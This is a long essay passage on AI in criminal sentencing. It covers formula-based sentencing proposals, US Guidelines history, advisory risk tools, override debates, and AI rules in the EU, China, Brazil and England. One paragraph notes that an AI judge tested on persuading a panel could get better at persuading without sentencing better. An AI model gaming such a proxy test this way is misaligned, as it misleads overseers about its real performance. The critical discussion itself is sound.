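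Chiao returned to the subject in a chapter on whether human judges are more transparent than algorithms, published in *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection edited by Jesper Ryberg and Julian Roberts. He wants people to compare computers with today's courts rather than with an ideal that no court has achieved. That comparison deals with many complaints about AI. For example, if a judge can't fully explain why a sentence is four years rather than five, a machine's failure to do so is no reason to prefer the judge.

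Sigrid van Wingerden and Mojca Plesničar reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* (2022), in the same book, that nobody can call a change an improvement without saying what ideal it should move towards. They agree that small gains over the status quo are worth having. Their own standard is legitimacy, which covers both whether a decision-maker deserves acceptance and whether people accept it.

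Chiao could answer that some improvements need very little theory. Hardly anyone thinks a sentence should depend on which judge happens to hear the case, so removing that influence looks like progress on any view of punishment. But suppose two burglars each deserve two years. One judge gives the first burglar two years, and another gives the second burglar four. An algorithm trained on a generally harsh court's sentences gives them both four. This removes the disparity but doubles the total undeserved prison time, from two years to four. Ryberg, in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise questions whether reducing disparity with algorithms is always a gain for someone who thinks sentences should be proportionate to the crime. So van Wingerden and Plesničar are right that consistency isn't enough.

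In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi argue that people who favor AI because human judges are flawed oversimplify both humans and machines, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good reason not to reduce the comparison between judges and AI to one error rate, but a court should still make the comparison.

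### Freezing past practice

An algorithm that predicts what judges would do has to be trained on their past decisions. Judges' views of what crimes deserve change slowly, and each year's sentences now reflect those changes. Once software decides sentences, retraining it on new ones would mean training it on its own output, so it would tend to repeat its earlier decisions. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) calls this kind of danger "technological–legal lock-in" in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*.

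Legislatures and voters could still change the law. In 2014, 59% of Californian voters approved a measure that turned some drug possession offences and thefts of $950 or less into misdemeanours. Programmers could apply a new maximum penalty everywhere overnight, which human courts cannot do. But the old data would contain no sentences passed under the new law, so the model would have little basis for choosing a penalty below the maximum. A court system could keep the data current by sending a random share of cases to human judges, but it would then depend on the judges that AI was meant to replace.

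### A formula instead of a judge

Bagaric and Wolf avoid this problem by writing the rules down. They think a program could apply current guidelines, but they would rather start again with penalties based on the harm done and on evidence of what punishment achieves. They would abandon deterrence as a reason for longer sentences, because they read the research as showing that harsher sentences don't deter. They would also generally keep people out of prison unless they had committed serious sexual or violent offences. Most of their proposed starting points are well below the US federal guideline ranges of the time, although those for aggravated assault and rape fall within them:

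| Offence | Federal guidelines | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary of a home | 24–63 months | 0–6 months |
| Robbery with a weapon | 46–162 months | 2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 15–125 months | 5 years |
| Rape | 97 months to life | 10 years |
| First-degree murder | Life | 20 years |

The program then adjusts for aggravating and mitigating facts. Each has a maximum weight, and because a computer needs a single figure, Bagaric and Wolf use half the maximum. A record of serious violence can increase a sentence by up to 50%, so the program adds 25%. A guilty plea can reduce it by up to 25%, so the program subtracts 12.5%. An armed robber with both would get 24 months plus a net 12.5%, or 27 months. Applying the percentages one after the other would instead give 26.25 months, so even with a rule this simple, someone must choose a method and defend it.

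The computer would replace judges in setting the penalty, but judges would still decide disputed facts. The savings would therefore be smaller than the speed of the calculation suggests, although lawyers would also spend less time arguing about the sentence.

The usual objection to fixed penalties is that they treat different cases alike. Bagaric and Wolf, who take this objection from the criminologist Michael Tonry, reply that nobody has shown that discretion makes sentences fairer rather than just more varied. That is a reasonable challenge to judges, but the proposed formula is vulnerable to Tonry's objection. A "high level of harm" adds 5%, which for an aggravated assault is three months, whether the victim lost an eye or the use of both legs. A guilty plea on the first day earns the same discount as one on the morning of the trial. Finer categories would help, but somebody would have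 to decide which category each case belonged in, and that fact-finding would restore much of the judge's discretion.

Prosecutors would also gain power. Under the proposed table, robbery without a weapon carries one year and robbery with a weapon carries two, so a prosecutor's decision to charge the weapon would add a year in prison. Bagaric and Wolf acknowledge that prosecutors have used mandatory penalties to extract guilty pleas. They expect milder penalties to solve this, but those would reduce the pressure to plead guilty without removing it.

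They sensibly propose a trial before any real use. Researchers would code about 150,000 federal cases from two years, build an algorithm from them, and run it alongside the courts for a year without affecting anyone's sentence. A second algorithm would apply the reformed penalties to the same cases. The trial could reveal absurd results, but it could not show which sentence was right when the algorithm and the judge disagreed, because that depends on the aims chosen for sentencing.

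Bagaric later worked with Dan Hunter, a legal scholar interested in AI itself. In *Erasing the Bias Against Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Future Criminality* (2020), Bagaric, Hunter and Nigel Stobbs argue for using AI to predict reoffending, which they call the most important single influence on sentencing outcomes. According to their subtitle, algorithms "are color blind and never tire". Algorithms don't tire, but calling them color blind is too generous, and Bagaric and Wolf had already warned that counting previous convictions can disadvantage Black offenders.

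### Who chooses the values

Much of the fairness that Bagaric and Wolf promise comes from shorter sentences, which human judges could also impose if the law required it. Whether to shorten sentences is therefore more a political choice than a technical one. Bagaric and Wolf hope that computerisation would prompt legislators to reconsider the whole system, but many voters would object to cutting the starting point for burglary to six months at most, and they would have a right to be heard.

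Christoph Winter, a legal scholar who works on AI, discusses democratic control in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022). Like Chiao, he uses human judges as the benchmark, and he is hopeful that AI can treat citizens more equally. He also sees a democratic benefit in making visible the trade-offs that judges now leave unstated, such as how many more people a court must lock up to prevent a given amount of crime. His greatest concern is judicial independence. Shifting power from judges to advanced AI could weaken the separation of powers, and he thinks it is still unclear how to prevent that.

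Winter, Nicholas Hollman and David Manheim then asked how to get an artificial judge to follow a legal system's values, whatever those are. Their *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence* (2023) borrows two ideas from AI safety research. *Specification* means defining the system's goal so that it pursues what people intended and not a flawed substitute. *Assurance* means being able to monitor and correct the system once it is running.

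Volokh's test measures whether a system can persuade a panel, as a substitute for measuring whether it sentences well. A system trained to persuade could get better at it without sentencing any better. The panel also examines the machine before its promotion, so it doesn't test later updates or how the machine handles new kinds of case. A state that wanted to replace judges would need to keep testing the software for as long as it used it, and give someone outside the government the power to switch it off.

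### Doubts about a right to a human decision

If offenders had a right to a human judge, courts could not let even an excellent machine decide sentences. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about individuals, and harm to society at large. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He also finds the line between human and machine decisions less clear than it looks, because people design the software and choose its data. Humans are therefore involved in both kinds of decision, and the dispute is about when they get involved.

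Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose the pipes, and their hit rate was far lower. Sentencing differs from this example because a defendant has an interest in being heard.

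Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that none of the grounds offered for this right, including dignity, justifies it. He still wants people involved, and he wants the law to give them other ways to shape and contest automated decisions, before and after they are made. So someone can reject the right and still oppose a sentencing machine that nobody can challenge.

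Huq would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He thinks machines are suited to decisions that courts or agencies make often and have plenty of past data on, including the predictive judgments in bail and sentencing. A court can check a prediction of reoffending against later convictions, but no later event can show whether an offender deserved four years. Huq therefore gives good reasons to let machines predict risk, but not to let them choose the sentence.

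### Small civil disputes

Volokh expects people to accept machine decisions in commercial disputes long before anyone imposes them on criminal defendants. For a while, Estonia seemed to have begun this shift. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story, and Crootof opened her article with it, giving the limit for claims as €7,000.

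The report was wrong. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a simple procedure that accounted for about half of civil cases. It was also using machine learning to transcribe hearings and anonymise judgments. Even as reported, the robot judge would have decided contract claims, with appeal to a human, and would not have sentenced anyone.

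The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation, offers an AI arbitrator. According to Vos, it handles two-party construction disputes using only documents, up to a limit he has seen given as both $25,000 and $50,000. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator then tests the reasoning and reviews the decision, so the AI is closer to an adviser than a replacement.

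Bridget McCormack, the association's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, has long argued that most people and small businesses cannot afford to have their disputes resolved properly, and she presents AI as a way to change that. Her argument is a strong reason to offer cheap arbitration, but it does not apply to sentencing, because no convicted offender goes without a sentence for lack of money.

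An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. People who agree to an AI arbitrator accept the risk of its mistakes in return for a quicker and cheaper result, and they can refuse one they distrust. Volokh suggests that consumer and business groups could agree on test cases and acceptable answers before endorsing an AI arbitrator. Vos points out that even consent may not be enough, since courts can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy.

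### Whether a defendant could choose a machine

A convicted defendant can still make some valid choices, even though the state brought him to court and he can't go elsewhere. David Lat, a lawyer who writes a column for Bloomberg Law, would happily have let a "judge-bot" rule on his traffic ticket. He suggests that courts try AI in minor cases where all the parties consent, perhaps with a right of appeal to a human judge.

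Criminal courts already accept choices made under heavy pressure. Most American convictions follow guilty pleas, in which defendants give up their right to a trial, and in *Brady v. United States* (1970) the Supreme Court upheld a plea by a man who wanted to avoid the risk of a death sentence. If courts treat such a plea as voluntary, they can hardly hold that nobody could voluntarily choose software over a judge.

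But defendants can only choose a decision-maker that the law provides. US federal law has a useful precedent in its rule for misdemeanours more serious than petty offences. Magistrate judges, who rank below district judges, can try these cases only if the defendant expressly consents and gives up the right to trial, judgment and sentencing by a district judge. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI. The prosecution would probably want a say too. In *Singer v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has no constitutional right to insist on a judge instead of a jury if the government objects.

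It would be hard to decide when defendants should choose between a judge and the machine. Any defendant could use a published formula to calculate the machine's sentence in advance. Suppose it is 27 months, and the two judges at the court would give 20 and 40. If defendants know which judge they have, those with the lenient judge will stay and those with the harsh one will choose the machine. With equal numbers before each judge, the average sentence falls from 30 months to 23.5, although nobody has decided that the crime deserves less. The court could make defendants choose before it assigns a judge, but their consent would then be less informed.

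It therefore seems possible for an offender to make a valid choice to be sentenced by a machine, given a statute, a defence lawyer's advice, the prosecution's agreement and a human appeal. But offering that choice would be hard to reconcile with the argument for replacement, because two people who had committed the same crime could again get different sentences depending on which judge or machine decided their case.

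## The case for AI as adviser and the judge as decision-maker

Someone can accept most of the complaints about human judges and still not want a machine to pass sentence. Supporters of an advisory role for AI think software and judges can catch some of each other's mistakes, because software treats the recorded facts the same way every time and a judge can notice facts that nobody recorded. They think the judge should have the last word, because the law can make a judge give reasons and a higher court can correct the sentence. The British judges in the focus groups wanted roughly this arrangement, and several countries have adopted it in official rules, though practice may differ.

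### What the argument assumes

The claim that software is consistent is mostly true of risk worksheets and other formulas. Two offenders with the same entries get the same score, however tired the judge is. But people make the entries, so if one probation officer records a missed appointment as a breach of supervision and another does not, the scores will differ. A large language model may give different answers even on identical files. A tool can also be consistently wrong, so a risk score is worth having only if it predicts reoffending fairly well.

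Judges see more than the software does. They hear the offender speak and read letters that the worksheet has no place for. This extra information (U in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation) helps only if what judges learn from it outweighs the noise (ε). The best test is to look at cases in which judges departed from a tool's prediction and check whether the judge or the tool turned out to be right. Most of the good evidence comes from bail decisions rather than sentencing.

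The judge and the tool can correct each other only if the judge can also tell which of them is wrong. Suppose a tool correctly predicts for 700 of 1,000 offenders whether they will reoffend, a judge working alone is right about 650, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 455 | 245 | 700 |
| Tool wrong | 195 | 105 | 300 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

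The judge and the tool disagree about 440 people. A judge who always knew which prediction to trust would get 895 right, far more than either could alone. A judge who always deferred to the tool would get 700. To beat that, the judge has to pick the right side in more than 245 of the 440 disagreements, or about 56%. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would average 675, which is worse than deferring.

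In practice, judges and tools probably tend to make the same mistakes, since both rely heavily on the criminal record. If both were wrong about the same 250 people, they would disagree about only 150. The best possible total of correct predictions would fall to 750, and the judge would have to choose correctly in two-thirds of the disagreements to match the tool. The argument therefore holds only if judges are good at spotting the tool's mistakes, which is a different skill from predicting well on their own.

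The last assumption is that a human decision comes with reasons that someone can check. *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that federal judges in the United States need only say that they considered the relevant factors, and that appeal courts review the sentence only for abuse of discretion. Donohue calls the judge "quite nearly the same black box that the algorithm is". The remark was meant to defend software against the charge of opacity, but it also weakens the case for leaving the decision to a judge. A legislature could require fuller reasons, but they would need to disclose what part the software played, and appeal courts would have to be willing to act on them. Appeals by people whose judges saw a risk score show how willing they have been.

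### The US Sentencing Guidelines

The United States has already tried binding federal judges to a formula, written by committees rather than programmers. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 to reduce disparities between sentences, and created the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines. The top of each sentencing range could generally be no more than 25% above the bottom, so a range that started at 40 months could go no higher than 50.

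The Commission first asked two committees for drafts, one based on what offenders deserve and the other on preventing crime. The crime-control committee, led by the economist Michael Block, had data on much of the federal system but found the task too big for the methods of the time, and never produced a workable draft. The "Just Deserts" committee, led by the law professor Paul Robinson, tried to list and quantify every harm an offence could cause. Under its draft of July 1986, users had to calculate the fourth root of the property damage. Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge and a member of the Commission, was among those who thought the draft unworkable. The final version, from which Robinson dissented, was simpler and drew more on past sentences.

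Under the finished Guidelines, the charged offence set the starting point for the sentence, and facts about how the offender had committed it moved the sentence up or down. Donohue writes that the judge's only task was to enter data into the Commission's tables. That is a slight exaggeration, because the law allowed departures for circumstances the Commission had not adequately considered. But judges felt the loss of discretion keenly when they could see aggravating and mitigating facts that they were not allowed to use. Many district judges ruled the Guidelines unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld them in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). In *Fear of Judging* (1998), the law professor Kate Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes complained that the Guidelines "seek not to augment but to replace the knowledge and experience of judges".

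Donohue concludes that judges objected to the Guidelines mainly because they lost discretion, not because they thought the Guidelines were inaccurate, and that they would also object to any binding system based on machine learning. That is plausible, but the Guidelines were also severe. Congress had told the Commission that many existing sentences were too light, and the narrow ranges allowed alternatives to prison only for the most minor offences. It is hard to know how much judges would have objected to binding guidelines with shorter sentences.

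The Supreme Court ended the binding system in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it, for which the Guidelines allowed at most 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the minimum to 360 months, which Booker received. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because the mandatory range depended on facts that no jury had found. A second majority, in an opinion by Breyer, remedied the violation by making the Guidelines advisory.

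*Booker* is therefore a weaker precedent for judicial discretion than it first appears, because the Court was protecting the jury's role as fact-finder from judges. A binding program that used only facts the jury had found, or the defendant had admitted, might not break the same rule.

The change still provides a rare test of what happens when a binding formula becomes advice. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but by 2018 about half of federal sentences fell outside it, according to the figures Donohue cites, some because prosecutors had asked for less. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, the economist and legal scholar Crystal Yang (2014) found that differences between judges had doubled since *Booker*. Some of that variation may reflect judges responding to facts the Guidelines ignored. But the more freedom judges have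 to correct a formula, the more the sentence can again depend on which judge hears the case. Supporters of an advisory role have to accept some of that disparity.

The Guidelines also kept much of their influence after they became advisory. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud when the Guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months, but by the time of sentencing they recommended 70 to 87, and the judge imposed 70. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that using the later range amounted to increasing the punishment after the crime, even though the judge had been free to sentence outside it. The Court reasoned that the Guidelines anchor sentences. *Anchoring* is the influence of a number seen first on a later judgment.

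### Guidelines compared with risk scores

Donohue calls the effect of guidelines "starting-point anchoring", because judges begin from the guideline range. Donohue argues that risk scores can cause a worse effect, "philosophy anchoring". A score of 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending draws attention to incapacitation and away from retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation, for which the judge has no comparable number. A guideline range is at least meant to reflect all four purposes.

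Donohue gives two further reasons to worry more about risk scores. Software produces a single definite answer, whereas a human assessor might treat a worksheet as a rough guide. Judges may also be more reluctant to override a sophisticated tool than to depart from a guideline, which they often do.

The point about purposes is the best of these, but it has little to do with machine learning. An LSI-R score that an officer adds up by hand also measures only the risk of reoffending. Donohue treats COMPAS as a machine-learning system, but the published formula for its violence score is a weighted sum of five factors. If judges defer to software because it seems sophisticated, its reputation may matter more than how it works.

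Risk scores do not always lead to prison. Virginia designed its nonviolent tool to divert low-risk offenders from prison, although Donohue writes that such tools aim to identify likely reoffenders and keep them locked up. A high or low score may dominate the judge's thinking. Someone who committed a serious crime but scores 2 out of 10 may get a lighter sentence than a judge concerned with what offenders deserve would have thought right.

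One possible response is to advise judges on more than risk. Donohue contrasts the machine as "mentor" with the machine as "master", which is how judges experienced the binding Guidelines, and as "manipulator", which risk scores could become. The simplest kind of mentor is a searchable record of other judges' past decisions.

### Databases of past sentences

A sentencing information system lets a judge look up earlier cases and their penalties, but it gives no score and recommends no sentence. In an example Donohue borrows from Scotland, a young man robbed a shop with a knife and hurt nobody. The judge could search for other knife robberies, other young robbers or other robberies without injury, and compare the results.

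Researchers at the University of Strathclyde built a system like this in the 1990s for Scotland's High Court, which tries the country's most serious crimes. Judges began using it in the early 2000s but later stopped. Since 2015, Scotland has had a sentencing council that writes guidelines.

New South Wales had more lasting success. Its Judicial Commission, a public body that also trains judges and examines complaints against them, launched a sentencing database in the late 1980s and still runs one as part of a larger legal information service. A judge can choose an offence and see how often courts imposed each penalty for it. The database probably survived partly because a permanent body maintains it and its data come from official crime statistics, so judges don't have to enter their own cases. In the United States, where judges and their staff would have to do much of that work, few courts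 have adopted such systems.

A sentencing tool can remain in use without judges following its statistics. In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), the High Court of Australia said that courts should seek consistency in applying legal principles, not numerical equivalence. A graph of past sentences shows which sentences judges imposed, but not their reasons.

A database also leaves the judge to decide which cases count as similar. The knife robber could be compared with other young offenders or with other people who robbed with a knife, and the typical sentences for those two groups may be quite different. A judge who has already made up his mind can search until he finds support. Such a system is more useful to a judge who wants to know what colleagues do than to a legislature that wants to constrain a judge who ignores them.

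Donohue proposed two improvements. One was to use speech recognition and language-processing software to extract the facts and reasons from transcripts, so that nobody had to type them in. Today's language models can do much of this. The other was an assistant that would alert the judge while the judge was deciding. It could point out an unusual feature of the case, or warn that the proposed sentence departed from the judge's own past practice or from colleagues' sentences. Unlike a risk score, such a warning need not favour one purpose of punishment, and it would reach judges who would never think to search a database. Donohue admits that a badly made assistant could be annoying, or could amount to improper private influence on the judge, since neither side would see its advice. The second danger is more serious, but disclosing the advice to both sides would largely remove it.

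### Rules that leave the decision to a judge

The EU AI Act (2024) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it helps a court to research facts and law or to apply "the law to a concrete set of facts". The European Commission gives the example of software that prepares suggestions for a decision "based on outcomes of similar previous cases", which describes a sentence recommendation system almost exactly. High-risk systems are lawful but come with extra duties. A system can be exempt from those duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" (Article 6, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*).

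A supplier can't avoid the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this issue. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that the Act requires such involvement in high-risk systems rather than treating it as a reason to exempt them.

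Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". Whoever oversees a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Because the article requires only that oversight be possible, a system may meet the design standard even if a busy judge never questions it. Article 26 adds duties for courts that use such systems, including assigning oversight to competent people and telling those affected that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them. Article 86 gives those people a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

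The clearest statement about judges is in Recital 61 of the EU AI Act (2024), which says that AI may support a judge's power to decide but should not replace it, and that "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But a recital explains a law's purpose and cannot create a duty by itself, and the Act's articles do not explicitly prohibit a machine from passing sentence. An EU directive on data in criminal justice comes closer to a prohibition. It forbids purely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone, but lets legislation authorise them if the person has at least a right to human intervention.

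None of the high-risk duties applies to courts yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that suppliers need. An amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley reports came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems like these.

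In China, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) state that "AI shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances. AI's results are "for supplemental references only", judges may decline to use it, and accountability "ultimately falls on the decision-maker". In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature again that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported.

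Unlike the EU, China promotes such tools. The same Opinions call for AI that helps decide all types of case, finds similar cases and warns when a decision deviates from the usual standards. A judge who is free to reject a recommendation may therefore still have to worry about who sees the warning. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, notes that the Opinions are guidance and not enforceable regulation, although judges can face discipline under other rules. It adds that the Opinions don't specify whether a court must tell the parties that it used AI.

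In Brazil, the National Council of Justice, which administers the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Briggs summarises its rules on language models in a speech about civil justice, but they also apply to criminal judges. Judges must take training before they use AI. If they use a commercial subscription instead of a tool that the courts provide, they are "personally and entirely responsible" for the decision and the information in it. Briggs finds no equivalent liability for approved court tools, even though a judge can rely just as heavily on one. Judges may choose whether to mention AI in a written decision, but the court's internal system must log its use automatically. The log would let the authorities investigate a suspicious judgment, but it would not help an offender who doesn't know it exists.

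Brazil is also the strictest of these jurisdictions about risk scores. Article 10 of the resolution forbids courts to rely, in their reasons for a decision, on AI that predicts reoffending from people's personality, characteristics or behaviour. Courts would find it very hard to use an instrument like COMPAS under that rule. The EU Act bans predictions of crime only if they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

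For England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". It is mostly about chatbots and has no rule on sentencing. Judges "must always read the underlying documents" and must not put private information into a public chatbot, which rules out entering most pre-sentence reports. The guidance recommends AI for summaries and administration but not for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment was based on the tools of October 2025 and could become outdated without affecting the rule on personal responsibility.

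English judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so they need not disclose their use of AI. Some disclose it anyway. Briggs cites a 2025 tax tribunal decision in which Judge McNall said he had used AI to help produce it.

| | AI advice on a sentence | Who is responsible | Must the court disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | Allowed, with high-risk duties | The supplier for design, the court for oversight | Yes, to the person affected |
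| China | Allowed and encouraged | The judge | The Opinions don't say |
| Brazil | Allowed if a judge reviews it, but most risk scores barred | The judge, expressly so for commercial tools | Optional in the judgment, automatic in an internal log |
| England and Wales | No specific rule, but chatbots not recommended for legal analysis | The judge | Generally no |

All four sets of rules leave the decision to a person. The Chinese, Brazilian and English rules make it clear to an institution whom to blame, but holding the judge responsible is of limited use to an offender who never learns that software suggested the sentence. Only the EU's rules would reliably give offenders the information they need to challenge the advice, and they will not get it until the end of 2027.

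### Whether advice decides too much

Vos says he finds it hardest to draw the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. AI can produce advice much faster than a judge can check it. He notes that Chinese criminal courts keep a human in the loop, but wonders how much time judges will spend checking as their confidence in the software grows. He thinks that if a judge has 1,000 proposed decisions to review, economic and time pressures will "inevitably" lead to approval.

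Whether that is inevitable depends on how many cases the judge gets. According to a study that Briggs cites, Brazilian judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day, which in an eight-hour day leaves about 53 minutes for each, including any hearing. If AI drafts led a court to expect 30 decisions a day, the judge would have 16 minutes for each. No judge could read a long file in that time, even if the guidance required it. A government that buys such software to save money will be tempted to set a target like that.

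Briggs asks whether people would still be getting a human judge if the judge only approved the AI's plan and reviewed its draft. He was speaking about civil claims, but the question is harder to dismiss when the draft is a prison sentence. He also doubts that judges who only review will keep the skills they need. If he is right, human oversight could weaken over a generation even if nobody changed the rules, because new judges would never have learned to sentence without AI.

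But judges don't always follow a tool's advice. Virginia's judges gave an alternative sanction to just under half of the offenders for whom the state's tool recommended one, and federal judges have departed from the Guidelines in large numbers since *Booker*. These examples are less reassuring about language models, which can also draft the judge's reasons. A judge using a worksheet has to write the judgment whether or not he follows the recommendation, but rejecting a finished draft means starting again, so it becomes easier to agree.

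### Whether overrides waste the tool's accuracy

People who trust the software have the opposite complaint, that judges will override it too often. If a tool predicts better than judges do, overriding it is more likely to make the prediction worse than better, unless the judge has information the tool lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, 1989), which reviewed research mostly on medical and psychological predictions, concluded that experts who were free to override a formula found too many such exceptions, and usually did worse than if they had just followed it.

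Judges may be no better at this than clinicians. A remorseful offender with a supportive family can look like an exception to a high score, but the tool was trained on the later records of people with high scores, many of whom were probably remorseful and had supportive families too. The objection is therefore strong for predictions of reoffending, and supporters of an advisory role need evidence that judges can do better than the experts in that review.

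The argument that judges waste a tool's accuracy by overriding it is much weaker for the sentence as a whole than for the prediction of risk. Suppose a tool correctly identifies a shoplifter as very likely to steal again, and the judge imposes a fine because prison would be out of proportion to the theft of a coat. The judge has not misjudged the risk. An override wastes the tool's accuracy only if the judge made it because of a worse prediction. Counting every override as an error assumes that the only purpose of sentencing is to prevent crime.

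The right to override the tool may also persuade judges to use it at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly, and that they forecast better as a result. Their participants were not judges, but judges' resistance to the mandatory Guidelines suggests that they value control at least as much. A tool that judges sometimes override badly could still do more good than one that is harder to override but that they ignore or campaign to abolish.

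The override rate alone can't settle either complaint. Judges who override 2% of recommendations may be rubber-stamping the rest or may have checked every one and found most of them sound, while those who override half may be correcting a bad tool or replacing a good tool's recommendations with worse decisions. Courts could help by having judges record whether they overrode a recommendation because they disagreed about the risk or because they thought the offender deserved a different sentence. Researchers could then check the disagreements about risk against whether the offenders reoffended.

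## Whether algorithms make fewer errors than judges

A four-year prison sentence for burglary can be wrong in three ways. The judge may have wrongly predicted that the burglar would offend again. Another judge in the same court may have given two years to someone with the same record for the same crime, which is unequal treatment. Or four years may be more than the burglary deserved, which makes the sentence disproportionate. Software could make fewer errors of one kind than judges do, and more of another.

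### What counts as an error

The only error that an offender's later behavior can reveal is a wrong prediction. Researchers can detect unequal treatment by comparing sentences, but they can't use the comparison to determine whether the right sentence was two years or four.

Theories of punishment don't determine the correct sentence for a crime. Retributivists agree that worse crimes should get harsher sentences, but six months for burglary and a year for robbery would satisfy that rule, and so would six years and twelve. If software proposes 15 months for a burglary where a judge would have given 18, nobody can show that either is wrong without first deciding how severely to punish burglars. Agreement with judges is no better as a test, because software that avoided a judge's prejudice would be rated less accurate for it. Only absurd sentences, such as life imprisonment for shoplifting,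 are easy to rule out.

Even at prediction, a tool that makes fewer mistakes than a judge is not always better. Suppose that among 1,000 offenders, a tool wrongly flags 200 as likely to reoffend and misses 50 who do, while a judge wrongly flags 80 and misses 180. The tool makes 250 mistakes and the judge 260. But if every flag adds a year in prison, the tool's wrong flags add 200 years of needless imprisonment and the judge's add 80. Whether identifying 130 more reoffenders justifies another 120 years of needless imprisonment depends partly on whether those reoffenders would go on to shoplift or to kill. Someone who thinks offenders should never be punished more than they deserve would also want to know how many of the added years exceeded that limit.

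### How consistent judges are

*Sentencing disparity* means different sentences for similar offenders and offences, such as when different judges hear the cases. The cleanest way to measure it is to give many judges the same file. Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge did this with 50 federal judges in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974). In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Differences between cases can't explain that range, but the judges worked from written files and had no sentencing guidelines.

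The gap between judges is smaller in real sentences. Many federal courts assign cases more or less at random, so over time each judge should get a similar mix. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith used this to compare judges in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). They found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, before the federal Guidelines, and by 11%, or 3.9 months, in the Guidelines' early years.

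These averages understate how much the choice of judge matters. A judge who is harsh on drug dealers and lenient on fraudsters can have the same average as a colleague with the opposite views, although every defendant would care which of them heard the case. But disparity need not mean that anyone has misjudged the facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a strict judge and a lenient one may differ only in which mistake worries them more, releasing a future offender or locking up someone harmless. More accurate predictions wouldn't cure the unequal treatment that results.

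Irrelevant numbers also affect sentences. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to read about a shoplifter and then roll dice to set the prosecutor's demand in months. The dice were loaded to total three or nine. Participants who rolled a nine chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three chose about five, although they all believed chance had set the number. The sentences were hypothetical, and not all the participants were judges.

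Better evidence of anchoring comes from courtrooms in Maryland, where about 10% of guideline worksheets contained calculation errors. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl showed in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012) that the mistaken recommendations pulled real sentences towards them, even though the guidelines were only advisory. Judges' susceptibility to anchoring is therefore a reason to want software that isn't susceptible, but it also means that a number from bad software could distort the sentences they give.

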